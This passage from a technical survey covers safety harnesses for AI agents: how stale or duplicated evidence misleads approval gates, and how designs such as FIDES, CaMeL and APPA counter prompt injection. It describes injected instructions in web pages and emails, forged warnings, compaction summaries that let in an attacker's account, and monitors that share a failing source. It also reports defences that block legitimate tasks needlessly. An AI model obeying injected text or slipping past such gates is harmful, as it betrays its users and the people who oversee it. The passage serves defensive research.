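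They call the work a preliminary pilot, and it used a single agent. Its users were simulated, so a loop could please them without attracting real users. Still, the result fits Wang and colleagues' estimate that rechecking beliefs against the environment would have applied to many of the failures they studied.

### When one check outlasts another

A correct reading can become outdated while the harness is still collecting the rest of its evidence. He and Yu illustrate this with a database failover, in which an agent switches from a failed main server to a copy. Three facts must hold: the harness has an up-to-date map of the servers, the copy is at most 100 milliseconds behind, and the old server has been isolated so that it can't keep accepting changes.

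| Check | Time it takes | How long the result is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the servers | 1.2 s | 30 s |
| Delay of the copy | 1.2 s | 5 s |
| Isolation of the old server | 6 s | 10 s |

If the harness runs the checks in this order, the delay check finishes at 2.4 seconds and its result expires at 7.4 seconds. The isolation check doesn't finish until 8.4 seconds. The harness then has three successful checks but can't use them, because the delay result has expired.

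The harness can solve this by starting the isolation check at 1.2 seconds and the delay check, whose result is short-lived, at 6.0 seconds. Neither check runs faster, but both finish at 7.2 seconds, when all three results are valid.

He and Yu prove a general condition for this. Let *C* be the time at which any required check finishes, *o* the time at which the harness observed a fact it relies on, and *v* the time for which that observation stays valid. Let *d* be the time needed to approve, dispatch and carry out the action, plus an allowance for clock error. A suitable moment for dispatch exists if and only if, for every required check and every observation,

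*C* − *o* ≤ *v* − *d*

If the delay check finishes before the isolation check starts, the isolation check ends at least six seconds after the observation. The observation is valid for only five seconds, so this order fails even if *d* is zero.

In the example, the five seconds run from the end of the delay check, but under the general condition they run from the observation, which may happen when the check begins. If they run from the beginning of the check, the delay reading in the improved schedule expires at 11.0 seconds instead of 12.2, which still leaves 3.8 seconds for the failover. Some checks fail in any order. If a check examines the database at time 0, takes ten seconds to process what it found and gives a result valid for eight, the result expires two seconds before it is available. The designer then needs a faster check or a good reason to accept older evidence.

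In simulations of 1,200 cases, He and Yu's scheduler produced a valid set of evidence in 1,075, compared with 647 for a scheduler that started each check as early as possible. Cases with expired evidence fell from 440 to 12. They generated the cases themselves and haven't tested the scheduler on a deployed system.

A validity period is only an assumption about how quickly the world changes. A two-second-old reading of the copy's delay may still be within its validity period but already be false because of a power cut one second ago. He and Yu therefore require the policy's author to set each period no longer than the fact can be trusted to last, but no period is short enough for a fact that can change at any moment.

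### Two monitors with one source

A second reading protects against a faulty monitor only if the two readings can fail independently. In another of He and Yu's examples, a harness needs two independent readings of the copy's delay and can choose from three monitors. Two cost one cent each, and the third, which queries the database directly, costs ten cents.

A harness that minimises cost picks the two cheap monitors. They have different names and belong to different products, but both get their data from the same proxy server, which has run out of memory and stalled. The harness therefore receives one stale reading twice, which can be mistaken for confirmation. The cheapest acceptable pair combines one cheap monitor with the direct query, for 11 cents.

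Monitors that share a source can be wrong at the same time far more often than independent ones. Suppose two monitors are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 readings. If a stalled shared proxy causes nine out of ten of their errors, both are wrong about 90 times in 10,000.

He and Yu's scheduler avoids such pairs by checking a list of each monitor's dependencies. It can't detect a dependency that nobody has listed, and in a large company few people may know that two products share a proxy. Harnesses can also require every reading to include the time of the original measurement. A stalled proxy would then be easier to catch, because a reply it sent at 10:00 would show that the figure was measured at 09:40.

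### Between the check and the action

A fact can also change after the last check. In LogAct, another program reduced the stored number after a voter had approved a subtraction. Similarly, an administrator could delete the only fresh backup of `orders` just after the gate confirms that it exists.

Checking again at dispatch shortens this gap without closing it. Whether that is good enough depends on the kind of fact:

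- A past event can't change. If a backup finished at 08:00 on Tuesday, that remains true, and one good check is enough.
- A fact that changes predictably, such as the backup's age, needs a calculation at dispatch from a stored time.
- A fact that someone else can change at any time, such as whether the backup still exists, has to be held fixed until the action ends.

The harness can keep the backup from changing by locking it until the deletion of `orders` has finished. Or it can have the storage server do the test, as in the remedy suggested for LogAct. In He and Yu's design, the approval also records the version of the state that the checks examined, and dispatch fails if that version has changed. This check catches changes made before dispatch but not during the action, so their rule requires the evidence to stay valid until the action ends.

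*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for controlling physical devices that makes the same distinction between past events and present states. Suppose a household robot opens a cabinet and verifies that the door is open, and then someone closes it. The record that the robot opened the cabinet stays in the history, but the robot can no longer rely on that record when it tries to put something inside.

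### When nobody knows whether an action worked

Sometimes the uncertain fact is the result of the agent's own action. Suppose an agent asks the backup tool to delete the oldest backup of `orders`, and the request times out. The tool may have failed, or it may have deleted the backup and lost the reply. If the first request worked, repeating it deletes a second backup.

Li and colleagues prove that in some such cases no harness can guarantee everything its owner would want, which is never to report success falsely, never to perform the action twice, and always to finish in the end. The argument compares two histories, as Moses's does:

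1. In one history the request worked, and in the other it failed. Every observation the harness can make, however long it waits, is the same in both.
2. To finish in the history where the request failed, the harness must eventually send it again.
3. Its information is the same in the other history, so it sends the request again there too and deletes a second backup.
4. If it never sends the request again, it never finishes in the history where the request failed, and reporting success there would be false.

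Choosing at random whether to retry doesn't help, because a harness that is certain to retry eventually in one history is certain to do so in the other. One solution is to find an observation that differs between the histories, such as a list of the existing backups. Another is to use a tool that recognises and ignores repeated requests. The agent could also name a particular backup, since repeating "delete backup 5498" does no harm if that backup is already gone.

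ADF-EA applies this reasoning through contracts. For each thing a device can do, a contract states what must hold beforehand, what effect to expect, what evidence would prove the effect, and what may happen after a failure. The model can change its plan, but it can't erase an unresolved outcome by doing so. When it requests an action again, the harness decides as follows:

| What the evidence shows | What the harness allows |
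|---|---|
| The outcome was open, and good evidence now shows that the effect is absent | A retry, if the contract permits one and attempts remain |
| The outcome is open, and the evidence is missing, old or contradictory | Another observation, or stopping |
| The action worked earlier, but its effect has gone and the next step needs it | A repair, which counts as a new action |
| The effect still holds | No repetition |

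Li and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered, using 43 simulated household tasks. In 15 tasks, a device acknowledged an action that had no effect. In 14, the action worked but the first evidence was out of date. In the other 14, a device needed for the next step was unavailable.

| Version | Success reported falsely | Tasks completed | Calls to an unavailable device | Needless stops |
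|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests go straight to the device | 15 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| ADF-EA without repeated observation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| ADF-EA without the check before the next step | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Full ADF-EA | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Without repeated observation, the system made no false reports but gave up on all 14 tasks that it could have finished. Repeated observation therefore helped it complete more tasks here, while not counting unproven effects as success prevented false reports. The version without any checks completed the same 14 tasks, but only because its actions happened to work. It also reported success in the 15 tasks where they didn't.

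If the evidence never arrives, the task stays unfinished. In three runs with a live model, the robot put an object into a container but no reading could confirm it. The harness blocked all four attempts to repeat the action, and the agent eventually stopped with the container still open. In a separate test, ADF-EA failed one of six new combinations of tasks because it needlessly required an action to produce a condition that already held at the start. All the tests used simulations, and Li and colleagues designed the faults and contracts themselves.

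### What a stored fact should carry with it

A bare number such as 216 gives a gate no way to apply any of these distinctions. The gate also needs the fact's provenance, the record of where it came from and how the system obtained it. A useful entry for `orders` might look like this:

```
fact:         last good backup finished Tuesday 08:00
about:        database 7731 ("orders")
produced by:  backup service, call 118
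observed at:  Tuesday 10:02
```

Code can now reject an entry that the model wrote itself, one that concerns an older database with the same name, or one that is too old. ADF-EA's contract for a heating task is stricter and requires three consecutive temperature readings, at least one second apart, from a device other than the heater. The readings must be no more than 20 seconds old, concern the right sample and lie between 79 and 81 °C. When Li and colleagues supplied one reading three times, the system did not count it as three and took further readings. When readings contradicted each other, the system recorded the outcome as unknown.

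*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives a formal account of when a system may rely on a message. In its running example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The recorded result is still true of the draft the agent checked, but it doesn't justify submitting the edited one.

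A reliable claim does not by itself justify a step. A claim is reliable if the message asserts it and the accepted rules of the domain, the sources, and the messages selected for the current call support it without contradiction. The sources must support that particular claim, not merely a similar one. Acting on the claim is justified only if the evidence is also current, the system has the authority to act, and the action's effect on the world is acceptable. For example, "The backup of `orders` is two hours old" can be reliable even though the agent has no permission to delete `orders`.

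A body of information can support a claim, its opposite, both, or neither. A field that holds only true or false can't express the last two cases. If one monitor reports a fresh backup and another a stale one, the entry should show the conflict, and if nobody has checked, it should show that too. A gate that needs positive evidence should stay shut in both cases, but the harness should investigate the conflict in the first and run the missing check in the second.

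If a summary made during compaction changes what a message means or claims, Alglave and Cousot treat the summary as a new message that has to pass the checks itself. A sentence that a language model wrote about the backup tool's output therefore doesn't have the tool's authority.

Their definition of a safe gate resembles Moses's principle. Given a list of possible worlds, the gate may accept an observation only if the action would be acceptable in every world that could have produced that observation. If the gate must also accept every time the action is acceptable, it needs observations that distinguish any two worlds that require opposite decisions, a condition much like Lin and Wonham's observability. It may have to consult more sources to get those observations. Finding the smallest sufficient set of sources is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

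Neither provenance nor this formal account can show that the original observation was correct. Provenance can prove that the number came from the backup service, but the service may have measured the wrong thing. Alglave and Cousot state that whoever builds the application must supply the domain rules, the meaning of each message, the list of what each source can support, and the policy. If the list of possible worlds omits a world where backups finish normally but can't be restored, a gate that satisfies every condition will still allow the deletion there. To discover this possibility, someone has to restore a backup from time to time and compare it with the original.

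## Which observations should be kept from steering the agent?

A safety rule works only if observations can change what the agent does, but defences against prompt injection often try to prevent such changes. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in data, such as a web page or an email, and an agent that should only read the data follows them. The backup tool's report and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, so a harness that lets one change the agent's actions may let the other do so too.

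A harness can try to detect hidden instructions, but *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) notes that attackers repeatedly defeat detectors by adapting to them. Many designers therefore judge data by its source instead of its content.

### Noninterference

The strictest rule of this kind is noninterference, which requires that changing the untrusted data never changes the agent's actions. Because a language model's output is partly random, the rule has to compare probabilities. Let *t* be the trusted input, *u* and *u*′ two versions of the untrusted input, and *a* any sequence of actions. Then

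Pr(*a* | *t*, *u*) = Pr(*a* | *t*, *u*′)

The earlier test measured whether a backup's age affects a deletion by subtracting one such probability from another. The company wanted a large difference, but noninterference requires a difference of zero. If the harness classed the backup tool as untrusted, the agent could not treat a fresh backup differently from a stale one.

A lot therefore depends on which sources the harness trusts. "Trusted" here means only that outsiders can't write to the source, so a trusted source can still be wrong, as when a backup service reports the wrong age for a backup.

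Noninterference can also protect secrets, by requiring that secret data never changes what outsiders can observe. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because an agent could hardly use a tool with publicly visible effects after reading anything secret. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) adds that realistic policies relax the rule by specifying which secret information a program may release.

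### Following a web page through a run

Information-flow labels are the usual way to apply a relaxed version of the rule. The harness labels every value, and anything made from both trusted and untrusted values counts as untrusted. The model's output takes the label of its whole context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a storage vendor's support address on the vendor's website and send a report about a failed backup to that address.

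| Step | New item | Its label | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | Trusted | Trusted |
| 2 | The model's call `fetch_page(vendor_site)` | Trusted | Trusted |
| 3 | The text of the web page | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 4 | The model's call `send_report(address, report)` | Untrusted | Untrusted |

If the policy allows only trusted calls to send anything, the harness refuses step 4, even if the page is harmless. It also refuses every later call of this kind in the same context.

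Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, reduces this drawback by storing the page in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. A separate "quarantined" model, which has no tools, extracts the address into another variable. The request to send the report now comes from a trusted context, although the address is still untrusted. A policy can require a trusted address while allowing untrusted text in the report. It would still refuse this call, but would allow it if the user had supplied the address. *Kairos* (2026) similarly releases a request to an address named in the task but holds back the same request to an address found in an email.

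Costa and colleagues tested their policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. They report that 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against agents with policy checks. But simple labelling without variables cut banking task completion from 98.8% to 37.5%, and FIDES reached only 52.5%. Many of the tasks that could no longer be completed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A policy that allowed these tasks would let untrusted text steer the agent.

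### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) has the model plan before any untrusted data arrives. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted data when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call.

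For the database, the privileged model might write this plan:

```
age = backup_age("orders")
if age <= 24:
    delete_database("orders")
else:
    alert_operator("orders")
```

The backup's age can still determine what happens, but only by selecting a branch already in the plan. Text in the tool's output cannot add a new step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. It is weaker than noninterference and suits the backup rule much better.

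A false age can still trigger the deletion. The plan also can't respond to facts nobody anticipated. If the agent finds a message from the legal department asking staff to keep `orders`, the privileged model never reads it, so the deletion goes ahead unless the plan included a check for such messages.

Anticipating everything is especially hard for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that plans for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo. Their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. They also confirmed that false observations can steer a run into the wrong branch, and tested cross-checks with a second model or the page's underlying code.

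Having the whole plan in advance lets code check it before anything runs. CaMeLoT does this with rules such as "confirm the host before isolating it", and it caught all seven unsafe plans that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote for a test. Such rules could also enforce the requirement suggested earlier for Graph Harness, that no plan delete a production database without a backup check.

### How well CaMeL has performed

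According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's published results show that it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests show similar security, but most show a larger drop in task performance.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked 17 tasks although there was no attack. In another 22, both allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted, and a better planning model might fix those failures. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. How much CaMeL reduces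 task completion evidently depends a great deal on the model, the policy and how testers connect CaMeL to the benchmark.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking of secrets. CaMeL updates a variable's label when the program changes the variable, but an unchanged variable can also reveal which branch the program took. They built a small programming language for agents that tracks labels throughout, and proved that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference.

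CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that data one agent treats as untrusted can reach a second agent as part of its instructions. The second agent then plans from that data, even though both agents follow CaMeL's rules. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels on the data. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The last two figures are so close that the demonstrated failure supports the remedy better than the benchmark does.

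### APPA: recovering from a blocked call

Labels can leave an agent stuck. In Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, a label (*R*, *t*) consists of the set *R* of people who may read the information and a level of trust *t*. When the agent reads something new, its label becomes

(*R*, *t*) ∧ (*R*′, *t*′) = (*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′))

As an agent reads more, its set of permitted readers can only shrink and its trust level can only fall. An agent that reads a public forum may therefore lose the right to write to an internal database, and Kravchenko and colleagues prove that further reading cannot restore that right.

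APPA checks each call twice. Before dispatch, it works out what the agent's label would be after the call and tests the policy against that. After the call, it checks the actual result before adding it to the context. When it blocks a call, it lists the ways forward that the policy permits, which may include:

- completing an earlier step that the policy requires, such as logging a clearance
- asking a person or program with the right authority to approve this exact call
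- passing the data through an approved program, for example one that removes personal details
- reading the data in a child branch, a temporary copy of the agent that the harness discards afterwards.

If a child branch returns ordinary text, the parent must accept any tighter restrictions that come with the text's label. The child can also pass its answer through an approved program before returning it. Alternatively, the parent can specify the answer's format in advance, such as a ticket number and a severity level from a fixed list, and APPA then rejects free text. Discarding the child does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

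Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models. On AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark, no attack succeeded in 720 runs, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks, no attack succeeded in 600 runs, and the agents completed 88% to 90% of tasks. With the protection off, they completed 90.0% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of runs.

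The recovery routes account for much of this. For GPT-5.6 Luna, completion on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without the list of remedies. However, Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's own mechanisms, and the FIDES policies they compared it with lacked several of the rules being tested. On AgentThreatBench with DeepSeek V4 Flash, both FIDES configurations completed more tasks than APPA, though some attacks succeeded against both configurations.

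AgentDojo was left out because GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of its planted instructions in 160 unprotected runs. With such a model, even a defence that did nothing would show zero successful attacks, so a perfect AgentDojo score with a recent model is weak evidence that the defence works.

### Letting untrusted data only tighten restrictions

An agent that ignored every untrusted message would miss some true warnings. A compromise is to let untrusted data add restrictions but never remove them. Let *P* be the set of actions that trusted facts permit, and *W*(*m*) the set that remains after the untrusted messages *m*. The scheduler may dispatch only the actions in

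*P* ∩ *W*(*m*)

Whatever the messages contain, this set is never larger than *P*. If the safety rule holds without the messages, it therefore holds with them. In code, the gate for the database might look like this:

```
def may_delete(db):
    if warning[db]:                       # any source may set this
        return False
    return trusted_age_hours(db) <= 24    # backup service only
```

Suppose someone forges an email about `orders`:

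| Actual age of the backup | Forged message | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | "The backup is fresh" | Deletion blocked | The database is safe |
| 2 hours | "The backup is stale" | Deletion blocked | The work stops needlessly |

The message that the backup is fresh may lead the model to request the deletion, but the gate blocks it because it takes the backup's age only from the backup service. The message that the backup is stale has an effect, but no data is lost.

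Several systems apply the same principle to permissions. In *AgentCap* (2026), an agent can pass a permission to a worker, but the worker's budget, time limit and right to delegate further can only shrink. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an untrusted tool result cannot establish that the user consented. *Agenra* (2026) lets the agent propose calls but not change the policy or issue approvals.

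The compromise assumes that refusing an action is safe, which is true for deleting a database but not for every action. If a main server has failed, a forged warning about its copy could block the switch to the copy and keep the service down. Blocking a new backup would also be harmful. The designer has to determine for each action whether wrongly refusing it is safer than wrongly allowing it.

Untrusted text can still influence which permitted action the model requests. It might lead the agent to delete a different database whose backup is fresh, and the backup rule would allow the deletion. To prevent this, the harness needs another restriction, such as a list of permitted databases taken from the user's request. Making the plan before reading the untrusted text, as in CaMeL, would also prevent it.

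The compromise also does not satisfy strict noninterference, since a forged warning changes what happens. Garby and colleagues' theorem is "termination-insensitive", which means that untrusted data may affect whether a program finishes. This allows a warning that ends the whole run, but not one that blocks a single deletion and lets the agent carry on differently.

### False alarms and who may release a block

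Whether a needless halt is worth risking depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *L* the loss from a wrong deletion and *C* the cost of a needless halt. Halting is worthwhile on average if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If losing `orders` would cost $1,000,000 and a halt costs $100, the harness should halt as long as more than about one warning in 10,000 is true. But anyone who can send one warning can send many. If staff need 15 minutes to review each one, forged warnings about 500 databases would take 125 hours. Limiting how many warnings one source can raise would help.

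Releasing a block loosens the restrictions, so the release must come from a trusted source. The agent can't be that source, because it may have read the forged message. A later email calling the warning a false alarm can't be either, because it could also be forged.

As with latches, code can release some blocks by itself. If a warning is about the backup's age, a new reading from the backup service can settle it, so a forged warning causes only one extra status call. If the warning is that the backup can't be restored, its age is irrelevant, and someone has to run a test restore. Automatic release also discards a true warning when the backup service is wrong, which is another reason to get an independent reading first.

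In other cases a person has to decide. As in Lo and colleagues' model, an approval in APPA covers only one exact call, and it leaves the agent's labels unchanged. Costa and colleagues warn that people who are asked to confirm too often grow tired of it and become easier to deceive. The reviewer should also see the backup service's reading and the source of the warning, because the agent's own summary may repeat the forgery.

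A summary made during compaction is an equally unsafe source of permission. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* tested two methods of generating a payment policy. Policies generated from the summary admitted an attacker's account in 91% of cases with one method and 59% with the other, while those generated from the user's own words never did. The proposed design lets the agent read the summary but gives the component that authorises actions only the user's messages, which the harness authenticates on arrival and carries unchanged through compaction.

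### Free text and narrow values

The harness can also limit the form in which untrusted data reaches the model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets a quarantined model pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can hold an instruction in words.

In their shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent that makes the purchase receives the median scores and the number of reviews. No attack succeeded against this agent or against similarly designed calendar and bug-fixing agents. The tests covered only attacks that make an agent depart from its task, and explicitly excluded false information. A single dishonest review barely moves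 the medians when there are many reviews, but someone who writes most of the reviews controls them.

FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry. A true-or-false value carries at most one bit, so a policy may let it influence an action that free text could not. But a false "yes" to "Is the backup fresh?" has the correct form and can still lead to the loss of a database. Kravchenko and colleagues likewise separate a value's form from its truth, so a value that a child branch returns in the correct form remains untrusted unless the deployment's designers have explicitly chosen to trust it.

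| Form of the value | From an email anyone could have sent | From the backup service |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | May contain instructions and may be false | May include text that outsiders wrote, such as a file name |
| A number of hours | Can't contain instructions but may be false | Can't contain instructions, and outsiders can't forge it |

The number 2 looks the same in both columns. If code copies it directly from the backup service, it can open the gate while it is current, but if a quarantined model copied it from an email, it should at most be able to keep the gate shut.
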